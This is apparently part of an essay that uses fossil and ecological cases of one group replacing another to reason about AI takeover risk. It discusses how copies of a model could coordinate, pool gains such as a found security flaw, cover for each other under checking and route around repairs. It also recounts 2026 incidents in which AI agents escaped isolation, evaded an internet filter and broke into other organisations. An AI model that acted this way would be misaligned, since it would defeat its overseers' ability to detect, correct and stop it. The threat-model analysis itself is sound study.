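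This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, since species that last half as long should go extinct twice as often. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh's explanation is that they compared large hypercarnivores with all other dogs, including small plant specialists that also tended to be short-lived. Large hypercarnivores may still have gone extinct more often than dogs with mixed diets.

Whole subfamilies fared worse. Each began with small dogs that ate a mixed diet, and each produced larger and more carnivorous species over time. The last member of the oldest subfamily was a large hypercarnivore that died out about 14.8 million years ago. A second subfamily then evolved in the same direction and vanished about two million years ago. In both, species began to go extinct faster than new ones formed after the lineages that led to large hypercarnivores had appeared. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh think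 that specialisation left these dogs' descendants with fewer ways to evolve. If so, a trait that helped individual hunters, and did their species no obvious harm, gradually limited how the clade could evolve.

Balisi and Van Valkenburgh's title goes further than their results by claiming a benefit to species. They found no sign that large hypercarnivores died out faster than other dogs before the last extinction, but a benefit to species would require them to last longer or produce more daughter species. The evidence for harm to the clade is also weak, because it comes from two extinct subfamilies, and neither size nor diet was significantly related to the rates of origination or extinction in any subfamily. If lineages rarely return to a mixed diet, specialists will be common at the end of a clade's history whatever causes its extinction, and Balisi and Van Valkenburgh accept that diet may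 not have been the ultimate cause.

### Bryozoans that overgrow their neighbours

Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, many of which form a crust on shells and rocks. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other and smothers the animals underneath. These contests sometimes fossilise, so palaeontologists can see which colony won. They have no such direct record of rodents competing with multituberculates for seeds.

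Liow, Di Martino and colleagues (2016), in *Interspecific interactions through 2 million years*, recorded 7,088 contests on 751 shells from New Zealand. All were between cheilostomes, the more diverse of the two bryozoan groups relevant here. Some species consistently won and others consistently lost, and only three species clearly changed over two million years. But the species that won more often did not have more colonies. *Crepidacantha crinispina* lost most of its contests and was common throughout, while *Escharoides excavata*, a strong competitor, disappeared from the area for almost two million years.

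Colony counts are only a rough guide to abundance, and some of the "winners" may have grown over colonies that were already dead. Still, winning contests is only one of the things that keep a species common. A bryozoan that loses contests at its edges can make up for it by producing more larvae or settling on fresh shells sooner.

The other group, the cyclostomes, once had more species and genera than the cheilostomes. Cheilostomes usually win when the two meet, and biologists have long treated their rise as a classic case of displacement. Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021) re-examined that rise in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, using 40,190 fossil occurrences from the past 150 million years. Between about 85 and 75 million years ago, cheilostomes came to make up more than half the bryozoan species in the average local assemblage. They overtook cyclostomes in number of genera worldwide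 at about the same time or slightly later, between 77 and 69 million years ago.

This is roughly what we would expect if local victories added up to global success, but two things can rise together without one causing the other. Lidgard and colleagues therefore used a test from economics called Granger causality. For example, if a café owner can forecast tomorrow's sales better from past sales and past hotel bookings than from past sales alone, then bookings "Granger-cause" sales. The test can mislead because it only measures prediction. A festival might fill the hotels first and the café a day later, so bookings would predict sales without causing them.

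In the version for fossils, *X*₁ might be the extinction rate of cheilostomes and *X*₂ that of cyclostomes, both as logarithms. The model for *X*₂ is

d*X*₂ = −α(*X*₂ − μ₂ − β[*X*₁ − μ₁]) d*t* + σ d*B*

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages, α is the strength of the pull back toward the usual level, and the last term adds random fluctuation. The important quantity is β. If β is zero, *X*₂ ignores *X*₁ and drifts back to its own average. If β is 0.5 and *X*₁ is 0.2 above its average, *X*₂ drifts toward a level 0.1 above its own. Lidgard and colleagues compared models with no link, a link in one direction or the other, links in both directions, and a simple correlation.

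If cheilostomes had displaced cyclostomes, a burst of new cheilostome genera should have slowed the appearance of new cyclostomes or sped up their extinction. For both effects, the model with no relationship did best. The clearest link was between the two groups' extinction rates, which seemed to influence each other. The model with this two-way link had a probability of 44%, against 11.4% for no relationship, which Lidgard and colleagues count as moderate support. Support for a two-way link between cheilostome extinction and cyclostome origination was weak.

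They call the links between the groups' rates "compelling evidence" of feedback, which seems too strong because the ranges of plausible values for β all include zero. The extinction rates also tended to rise together. As with clams and brachiopods, this suggests disasters that struck both groups, perhaps one slightly before the other, more than it suggests competition. The weaker link fits competition better, since new cyclostomes tended to appear after extinctions among cheilostomes.

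Lidgard and colleagues then tested whether the two groups' changing shares of species in local assemblages predicted origination or extinction in either group. In all four comparisons, the model with no relationship did best. New cheilostome genera had also been appearing faster than new cyclostome genera well before cheilostomes became the majority in local assemblages, which counts against the idea that local dominance came first and global success followed.

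The test did not include overgrowth contests, because too few assemblages have enough recorded contests. A group's share of the species on a patch of seabed is a poor measure of how often its colonies win, so overgrowth may have mattered without this analysis detecting it. But cyclostomes did not go into a lasting worldwide decline as cheilostomes continued to diversify. Their share shrank mainly because the cheilostome group grew, which is not displacement if the cyclostome group held steady.

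### What is the group in the AI case?

When a cheilostome smothers its neighbour, cheilostomes on other shells gain nothing. A supermarket chain can spend one shop's profits on opening another, but a clade has no common decision-maker that could use gains from one place in another. So the fossil record gives little support to the inference that AI systems would take over as a group because each of them outperforms the people it meets. That inference is more plausible if the systems can pool what they gain, as a single agent operating in many places could.

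Developers can run many copies of one model at once, but it is less clear whether these copies would amount to one actor. Bryozoans provide a parallel for either answer. The animals within a colony are clones that bud from a single founder, and the colony grows as a unit. But colonies of the same species compete with one another. Liow and colleagues found that these colonies stopped at a shared border more often than expected by chance, but about two-thirds of their contests still ended with one overgrowing the other.

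Biologists usually expect groups to fall apart in this way. *The Meaning of Death* explains that natural selection adapts individuals, and groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between members tends to destroy whatever they could gain by cooperating. A cell or an animal that gives up its own reproduction to help the others leaves fewer descendants, so this behavior tends to die out.

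Copies of a model are largely free of this problem. They don't have rival offspring, since people decide how many copies run. They have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. If the weights give them a goal about the world, such as getting a particular law passed, it doesn't matter to a copy which of them achieves it. A copy could even accept being shut down if the others carried on. Copies could also coordinate with little communication, since each can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place. And they could share what they gain. For example, a copy that finds a flaw in a security system could leave a note where the others will read it.

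A developer also tends to keep or retire all copies of a model version together, so the copies survive or disappear together, as the cells of a body do. Hermida and Okasha's criterion for an adapted unit is that it has traits that evolved because they benefited the unit as a whole. If developers kept the versions whose copies worked well together, versions could eventually meet something like this criterion. But developers would mostly select for usefulness to customers, and a version could be very useful without its copies forming a group that pursues its own goals.

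One argument against treating copies as one actor is that identical weights don't guarantee a common goal. Much of what a copy tries to do comes from its instructions, so if a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, the two copies work against each other. Even a goal built into the weights can put copies in conflict if it refers to the copy itself, just as two people conflict when each wants the last seat on a train.

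Copies also know different things. A copy that has spent a week on a company's accounts has information that a copy helping a student with an essay lacks, so the two may reach different conclusions about what to do. To pool their gains, copies need ways to send each other messages, money or computing power. The people who run them can restrict these channels or have one copy check another's work, although checking is less useful if both copies share a blind spot or would cover for each other.

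Similar behaviour can also be mistaken for joint action. A thousand clocks with the same manufacturing fault will all run slow without any coordination. A fault shared by a thousand copies of a model could still do widespread harm, with less warning than if the copies had failed one at a time. But if the copies had a common plan and someone repaired a few of them, the rest could change the plan to work around the repair, whereas repairing a few clocks has no effect on the others.

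Copies of a model are therefore most likely to act as one when they share a goal about the world and can exchange information freely, so a single model could behave as one actor in some settings and as many in others. AI systems in general are much less likely to act as one, because they come from competing developers and have different weights. They resemble a clade more than a colony, and one system could gain at the expense of another as easily as at the expense of people.

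## How fast does each kind of advantage act?

A group can acquire an advantage slowly and then prevail with it quickly. A stronger jaw evolves over many generations, but an animal that already has one when it reaches a new continent can use it on the first day. Learning and planning mainly help a group acquire an advantage faster. They may also help it prevail faster, depending on how the other side responds.

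### From 1% to 99%

The logistic model is a simple description of how one group replaces another. If a newcomer's share of all individuals is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a share of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4. In the model, the natural logarithm of the odds rises at a constant rate *r*:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *rt*

where *p*₀ is the share at the start and *t* is the time in years. The share follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while newcomers are rare, fastest when they reach half, and slowly again when few of the old group are left.

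When the newcomers' share rises from 1% to 99%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 99, and their logarithm rises by 2 ln(99), or about 9.2. The replacement therefore takes about 9.2/*r* years. If it takes 20 million years, roughly as long as multituberculates lived alongside rodents, *r* is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the odds double every 1.5 million years. If it takes 1,000 years, *r* is about 9.2 × 10⁻³ a year and the odds double every 75 years. The newcomers' share would then be 9% after 250 years, 50% after 500 and 91% after 750.

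The slower case implies an oddly small advantage. If both groups breed once a year, an *r* of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ means that newcomers leave about 1.0000005 descendants for each one their rivals leave, a difference too small to detect in the field. Newcomers that left just 1% more descendants each year would complete the replacement in a little over 900 years. A steady advantage in direct competition is therefore an unlikely explanation for a replacement that lasts millions of years. The advantage may have come and gone with the climate or existed only in some places, or the two groups may have competed very little.

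The rate *r* is the difference between the two groups' growth rates, so it describes an outcome rather than a trait. It is about 0.01 if the newcomers grow by 1% a year while the old group holds steady. It is the same if the newcomers hold steady while the old group shrinks by 1% a year for reasons unrelated to the newcomers, as the brachiopods may have done in the hot sea. Fitting the curve to fossil counts therefore shows how quickly the shares changed, but not whether better equipment caused the change.

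### Horse teeth

Early horses ate leaves. Later ones grazed on grass, which wears teeth down, and their cheek teeth became much taller. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, calculated the weakest natural selection that could have produced this change.

Lande used measurements of upper molars from four fossil species that lived between 50 and 8 million years ago. One cusp became about eleven times taller over that time. He expressed the change in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals in a population differ. On a logarithmic scale, the cusp's height rose by 44 standard deviations in about 17 million generations.

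How far a population responds to selection depends on *heritability*, the degree to which offspring resemble their parents in a trait. If the heritability of tooth height is 0.5 and the animals that breed have teeth 1 millimetre taller than the population's average, their offspring's teeth will be about 0.5 millimetres taller than that average. Nobody can measure heritability in an extinct horse, so Lande assumed 0.5, based on the teeth of living rodents.

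He then assumed the form of selection that needs the fewest deaths, in which every animal below a cut-off fails to breed and all the others breed equally. If the cut-off is *b* standard deviations below the average and selection is weak, the average changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = *h*²σ/√(2π) × exp(−*b*²/2)

where *h*² is the heritability and σ is the standard deviation. The fastest change in the height of the cusp came between *Mesohippus* and *Merychippus*, when it rose by 25.6 standard deviations in about 5 million generations. That is about five millionths of a standard deviation per generation. Solving the equation gives a cut-off about 4.6 standard deviations below the average, and only about two animals in a million fall that far below. So if two horses in every million failed to breed in each generation because their teeth were too short, that would have been enough. None of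 the other changes in the horses' teeth needed more.

Lande also considered whether the teeth could have changed without any selection. In a finite population, the average shifts a little in each generation because of which animals happen to breed. This is called random genetic drift, and it is stronger in smaller populations. Lande calculated the population size at which drift would have a 5% chance of producing a change at least as large as the observed one:

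*N*\* = (1.96)² *h*²*t*/(*z*/σ)²

where *t* is the number of generations and *z*/σ is the change in standard deviations. For the fastest change, this gives a threshold of roughly 10,000 animals. In a much larger population, drift would be an unlikely explanation.

The threshold refers to the effective population size, which is often much smaller than the number of animals, for example because a few stallions may father most of the foals. Lande concluded that the rates alone could not rule out drift, but he accepted that selection was at least involved because almost all horse lineages evolved teeth that were taller for their length. If selection was keeping teeth near the best height for browsing, drift would usually have moved a single population far from that height only if its effective size was below a few hundred.

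Two deaths in a million is a minimum that assumes the change was spread evenly over millions of years. If all of it instead took place in bursts totaling 5,000 of the 5 million generations, the same equation implies that about three animals in every thousand failed to breed, more than a thousand times as many. Another researcher found strong selection on the teeth of one *Merychippus* population, but Lande doubted that it was typical because a catastrophe seems to have preserved those fossils.

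### Why long averages look slow

In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared evolutionary rates from many sources and found that rates measured over longer intervals were lower. He used a unit called the *darwin*, a change by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years.

| Source of the measurements | Interval | Typical rate (darwins) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory selection experiments | 1.5 to 10 years | 60,000 |
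| Animals that colonised new places | 70 to 300 years | 400 |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 4 |
| Fossil record | Millions of years | 0.1 |

The horse cusp changed at about 0.06 darwins over 42 million years, which fits the last row. Lande's results show a similar pattern. His highest minimum, one death in 100,000, came from the shortest interval he examined, for the teeth of the hedgehog-sized mammal *Hyopsodus*.

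Most of the 600,000-fold difference between the laboratory and wild rates comes from averaging, although experimenters also apply strong selection in one direction. Populations can reverse direction, for example when a run of dry years favours large beaks and a run of wet years favours small ones. These changes partly cancel, so the average rate over a long period can understate how fast the population evolved within it. In the same way, a woman pacing her kitchen at about a metre per second would seem to have moved three metres in an hour if someone recorded only where she was at noon and at one o'clock.

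*Three modes of evolution?* (2024) reports that changes in fossil animals are just as large when researchers measure them over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. If average shell size changes by 20% in both cases, the rate is about 1,800 darwins over the century but only 1.8 over the longer interval.

*Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) explains that this problem affects nearly every comparison of rates with time. A rate is an amount of change divided by a time, so plotting rates against time means plotting a fraction against its own denominator. If the amount of change is unrelated to time, the rate must fall tenfold whenever the interval grows tenfold. De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six published datasets, the largest with 5,392 records of change in vertebrate body size. Differences in interval length explained over 99% of the relationship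 between rate and time.

Their simulations also gave measured rates that fell over longer periods, even when the underlying process never slowed down. Under pure drift, a lineage wanders at random, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. After a hundred times as long, it is typically only about ten times as far away, so its measured rate is about a tenth as high. De Lisle and Svensson recommend looking at how much change builds up over time instead of comparing rates.

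Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, argued that natural selection works from one generation to the next, and preferred to express rates in standard deviations per generation. This allows a fairer comparison between mice and elephants, which breed at very different speeds. The measured rate still depends on the length of the interval, because a million generations can include many reversals.

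Comparing the 20-million-year replacement with a few years of progress in AI therefore doesn't show that intelligence acts millions of times faster. The long average may hide many short periods of rapid change, and a rate measured over a few years may not last. A trait that kept growing at 60,000 darwins would be more than 400 times its original size after a century.

### Grey squirrels

Grey squirrels, which people brought to Britain from North America, have replaced red squirrels across much of the country. According to *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*, red squirrels were most widespread around 1900. Their range then shrank, slowly at first and faster from the 1920s. In 1945, the zoologist Monica Shorten found red squirrels in 126 of the 303 Essex parishes she surveyed. By 1970 they were nearly extinct in the county.

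A replacement that goes from 1% to 99% in 25 years has an *r* of about 0.37 a year, 800,000 times the rate in the 20-million-year case. Replacement can be even faster. *Disease threats posed by alien species*, which covers Cumbria from 1993 to 2003, reports that the two species overlapped for only three to four years before the reds disappeared locally.

The squirrelpox virus explains much of this speed. Grey squirrels carry it and rarely become ill, but it kills most red squirrels that catch it. *Disease threats posed by alien species* found that red squirrel populations declined 17 to 25 times faster in regions where greys carried the virus. If replacement were 20 times slower without the virus, one that takes four years with it would take about 80 years. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* likewise cites models in which greys replace reds up to 25 times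 faster when they carry the virus.

How fast grey squirrels replace reds also depends on habitat. In Craigvinean forest in Scotland, the two species seem to have coexisted for up to 30 years, according to *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*. Reds can persist alongside greys for a long time where most of the trees are conifers. Greys are physically much the same in Cumbria and Craigvinean, so a single value of *r* for "being a grey squirrel" would be wrong in at least one of those places.

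The squirrels show that a biological advantage can prevail within a few years if a group already has it when it meets its rival. Greys could already tolerate the virus when they arrived, so they did not have to learn anything or evolve a new defence. But they have replaced red squirrels only locally. Reds still live across Europe and northern Asia, and *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* put the number left in the UK at about 160,000, three-quarters of them in Scotland. Some of the gap between 25 years and 20 million years comes from comparing one county with a whole branch of the mammals.

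### Inventing an attack within a lifetime

If ready-made biological advantages can act that quickly, intelligence is most distinctive in how quickly it produces new ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues for this in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), an essay on human evolution. He starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which benefits from keeping it. Plants evolve poisons, and prey evolve speed or armour. The animals that eat them evolve livers that break down the poisons, or greater speed of their own. Each improvement on one side creates selection for a counter-adaptation on the other, so both escalate over many generations.

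People can get past these defences by reasoning about cause and effect. They make traps, drive herds toward waiting hunters and soak or cook plants to remove toxins. If a trap fails in the morning, the hunter can change it in the afternoon. The prey can evolve a defence only over many generations, as the animals that happen to avoid the trap leave more young than the others. Pinker concludes that humans have a "tremendous advantage in evolutionary arms races".

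He illustrates this with anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. An armadillo's burrow can run for many yards and have several entrances. The hunters light a smoky fire at one entrance, seal the others when smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for the animal to find where to dig. Once, they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it, while the others followed the noise from above. He laid the vine along the ground to show how far it had reached, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt. The burrow is a good defence against an animal that digs at random, but the hunters got around it in an afternoon.

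Pinker also cites the belief that prehistoric humans drove many species of large animals extinct when they first entered new regions. We would expect this if hunters improved faster than their prey. Large animals usually breed slowly, so they would have been among the least able to adapt in time.

The contrast between lifetimes and generations is less sharp than Pinker makes it. An armadillo that escapes can learn to fear smoke. Hunting can also change prey quickly. One of De Lisle and Svensson's datasets has 302 records of change within a single generation, mainly in harvested fish, and offspring inherit whatever part of that change is genetic. Some organisms breed so fast that they can evolve as quickly as people invent. Bacteria that divide every hour go through almost 9,000 generations in a year, so resistance to a drug can spread before chemists find a replacement.

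Human learning can also be slow. Chagnon's hunters inherited part of their method from earlier generations. Pinker cites evidence that hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until about age 18, and that their output peaks at 32. The knotted vine took minutes to invent, but only because the man who thought of it had spent years learning to hunt. Pinker's argument has force because even a 30-year apprenticeship is short compared with the time an armadillo lineage would need to evolve a different kind of burrow.

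### When both sides can learn

Unlike the armadillo, people who face a hostile AI system can work out how it carried out an attack and change their defences within days. The system can learn too, so the outcome depends on how quickly it finds new methods compared with how quickly people block them.

Suppose an AI system finds a new way into a company's computers every 30 days, and the company needs 10 days to discover and close each one. The company is exposed a third of the time. If the system finds a new way in every two days while the company still needs 10 days to close each one, five are open at any moment. By the same calculation, hunters who invent a trick every 25 years, against prey that need 10,000 years to evolve each defence, have 400 tricks that the prey cannot counter. The company is far better off than the prey, but it is now exposed all the time, because an intruder needs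 only one way in.

The ratio could favour AI even if its individual ideas are no better than a person's. Each hunter spends years learning the craft, whereas developers can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, as many times as their computers can run it. However, a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed until its developer retrains it. The model can adjust its approach during a task, but without notes or other memory it may have to rediscover a trick the next time.

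Faster thinking doesn't speed up every step of an attack. A system that plans an attack in a minute may still have to wait a week for a delivery or for an employee to open an email. No single ratio of speeds therefore applies to every activity, which is one difficulty with converting human history into AI years. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so the gap between them and an attacker may be much smaller than the gap between a machine and an unaided person. Unlike prey, people can switch off the attacker. If they can still reach all the copies, this stops every method of attack at once, including those that nobody has discovered.

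### AI systems and their developers in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. By May, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

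In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months, based on the tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year. As with evolutionary rates, a trend over a few years may not last.

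A system's time horizon indicates how much work it can do without a person stepping in, not how fast it works. A system with a 16-hour horizon might take 20 minutes or two days to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours, and it will fail at such tasks about half the time. A longer horizon affects how quickly people respond to problems, because they have fewer natural occasions to notice that something has gone wrong.

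An incident in July 2026 gives a more direct comparison of speeds. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them.

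The attack therefore took about three days, and OpenAI needed another week to trace it to its own systems. Broader measures took longer. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

OpenAI seems to have reacted faster in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said within five days that it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents probing US government websites over the summer. If that was the real reason, the response took weeks or months.

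People may also take a long time to notice an incident. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April. Anthropic may have known about some of these cases before announcing them, so it took at most about three months to notice them. But a developer that can stop a system within hours gains little from that ability if it takes weeks to discover the problem.

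These incidents tested human response under favourable conditions, because OpenAI and Anthropic owned the systems, kept records of the systems' actions and could turn them off. Hugging Face could repair its own defences but could not turn off the agents attacking it.

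## Is general intelligence less tied to a niche than a biological advantage?

Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels much faster in some British forests than in others, so a squirrel's success depends on the forest as well as on the squirrel. Biologists can express this by writing fitness as *w*(*g*, *e*), the fitness of genotype *g* in environment *e*. Calling a squirrel "fitter" is therefore incomplete without naming the forest.

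Suppose the short and tall dandelions described earlier scatter their seeds over three kinds of ground. The numbers in the table are invented, and *w* is a plant's expected number of offspring divided by the expected number for the type that does better on the same ground.

| Environment | Short plant: offspring | Tall plant: offspring | Short plant: *w* | Tall plant: *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mown weekly | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
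| Verge mown twice a year | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Uncut meadow | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Short plants do better on the lawn and tall plants do better in the other two places, so which type does better overall depends on how much of each kind of ground there is. If seeds fall equally on all three, short plants leave an average of 4.7 offspring and tall ones 4.3. If half the seeds fall on meadow and a quarter on each of the others, short plants leave an average of 3.75 and tall ones 4.5.

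The usefulness of strong jaws, heat tolerance and drifting larvae depended on conditions. People who consider general intelligence different claim that it stays useful in far more environments.

### Why no organism is best at everything

In 1979, the biologist Richard Law described an imaginary organism that maximises every component of fitness at once. It breeds from birth, has endless offspring and never dies. Biologists call it a *Darwinian demon*, and they use it to ask why natural selection has produced nothing like it.

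The usual explanation for these trade-offs is that resources are limited. According to *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs*, an animal has limited energy and cannot use the same energy for two components of fitness. Species that have many young, for example, often live shorter lives. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* adds that the same trade-off can appear within a species, where individuals that invest heavily in reproduction may age faster.

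*The stagnation paradox* gives the example of parents that raise too large a brood and then struggle to survive to breed again. Suppose a bird that raises two chicks a year has a 70% chance of living to the next breeding season, one that raises four has a 60% chance, and one that raises six has a 30% chance. On average they will breed 3.3, 2.5 and 1.4 times, so they will raise about 6.7, 10 and 8.6 chicks in their lives. Four a year is best. (Lifetime totals can mislead in a growing population, where young born early contribute more to later generations.)

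Now suppose a new predator kills nine out of ten of the adults that would otherwise have survived. The totals become 2.2, 4.3 and 6.2, so six a year is best. Saving strength for next year does little good when few birds survive to use it, so trade-offs help explain why rankings reverse.

Trade-offs don't rule out all-round improvement, however. According to *Different but equal*, physics and ecology limit which combinations of traits are possible, and species tend to evolve toward the edge of that range. A species has to give up one thing to gain another only once it reaches the edge. Before then, it can get better at several things at once, and an evolutionary novelty could move the edge.

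Flexibility can also reduce the conflict. A dandelion that could detect mowing and grow short or tall to suit would leave 8 offspring on the lawn, 6 on the verge and 5 in the meadow, an average of 6.3 if its seeds fell equally on all three. The short plant averaged 4.7, so the flexible one would do better as long as detecting and switching reduced its average by less than about 1.7 offspring. Many real plants similarly grow taller in the shade.

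A plant has ready responses only to conditions its ancestors met often enough for selection to shape those responses. A person can also respond to conditions none of her ancestors met, such as a flat tyre. This is the best reason to think that general intelligence is less tied to a niche. It still has trade-offs, because brains use a lot of energy and children need years to learn. Whether it improves fitness overall depends on how often conditions change and whether the animal can do anything about those changes.

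### Adding up performance over environments

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea of a broad ability into a formula. They started from an informal definition close to the one given earlier, and arrived at

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*.

The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that uses the same history to assign probabilities to the agent's next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing "one" every time is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and switch.

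*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. *E* contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The weighted sum, Υ(π), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

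Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three scores about 0.09, some 90 times as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It would score very low, below a simple program that remembers which actions have earned rewards. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still play well, but engineers would have to modify Deep Blue.

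*V*(π, μ) resembles *w*(*g*, *e*), since each measures the success of one thing in one environment. Researchers could also add up fitness over environments, as the average numbers of dandelion offspring did. But only reproduction counts toward fitness, whereas each environment in Legg and Hutter's sum has its own goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Their sum also includes environments the agent will never meet, while a dandelion's fitness doesn't depend on how well it would have grown in a habitat that no longer exists.

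The sum also omits two things that matter in biology. Fitness is relative to rivals, but Υ doesn't depend on how anyone else performs, so we can't tell from a high score who would win a contest. Υ also leaves out the resources an ability requires. Legg and Hutter defend this by saying that a rat with a human's learning and problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable as a definition of intelligence, but natural selection would favour the rat's brain if both brains did the same job.

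Legg and Hutter built breadth into their definition of intelligence, so citing their formula as evidence that intelligence isn't tied to a niche would be circular. The definition describes a broad advantage but doesn't show that people or machines have one. The formula can't be used to test this directly either, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside and tries to approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter even wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

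The weights are also a problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, or strictly with the *reference machine* that runs the program. A translator from one language to another has a fixed length, which limits how much any environment's complexity can change. But even a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can alter which of two agents ranks higher, although they expect little effect on very intelligent agents.

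*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists two problems with the measure, this dependence and a bias toward simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A coral reef or a stock exchange presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could have a nearly perfect score and fail in both. The choice of weights matters here for the same reason the amount of meadow mattered to the dandelions.

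AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is a counterpart to the Darwinian demon. In each environment it does as well in the long run as any general agent could. No computer can run it, because it would have to weigh every computable environment consistent with what it has seen. Limits on computation rule out AIXI, just as limits on energy rule out the demon. Real agents have to make do with limited resources, which gives them reason to specialise.

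### The no-free-lunch theorem

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out broad advantages. In its usual form, it states that all methods of solving problems perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

For example, a forecaster has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and has to guess the next one. Two of the 64 possible six-digit binary sequences begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all 64 are equally likely, someone who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, as will someone who expects it to break.

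Legg and Hutter report that Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight all environments equally, which would be impossible anyway with infinitely many environments. Their weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

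The more general reply is that the real world is more regular than a uniform draw from all possible problems. Objects keep falling, winter follows autumn, and a child burned by one stove is right to be careful with the next. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. An intelligent player soon learns to accept each note, but the man shoots anyone who accepts the thirteenth. Such games are rare in practice, but in a uniform draw they would be as common as games in which accepting stays safe, and learning from experience would be useless.

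This is a good reply, but it shows only that a broad advantage is possible. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that someone might prove a stronger theorem that limits every agent a computer can run. The reply also applies to jaws, since a guinea pig's molars are useful because plants have been tough for a long time and will probably stay tough. Inherited traits and intelligence both depend on regularities in the world, but intelligence lets a single agent exploit more of them.

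General intelligence therefore also has a niche, which is the set of environments whose patterns the agent can learn before they harm it. That niche could be enormous compared with a snail's. We have to look at actual agents, starting with humans, to find out how wide it is.

### The human range

Ecologists distinguish generalists, which eat many foods and tolerate many conditions, from specialists, which have a narrow diet and need particular surroundings. Roberts and Stewart (2018), in *Defining the ‘generalist specialist’ niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens*, argued that our species is both, because it lived in a wide variety of places and specialised in some of the most extreme ones. They reviewed archaeological and environmental evidence from 300,000 to 12,000 years ago and compared *Homo sapiens* with other members of the genus *Homo*.

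*Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche*, a summary of the review by the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, gives mountain rainforest foragers and Arctic mammoth hunters as examples of specialist populations within a generalist species. Humans had moved to higher elevations than other members of the genus by 80,000 to 50,000 years ago. By at least 45,000 years ago, they were rapidly colonising the Arctic and tropical rainforests.

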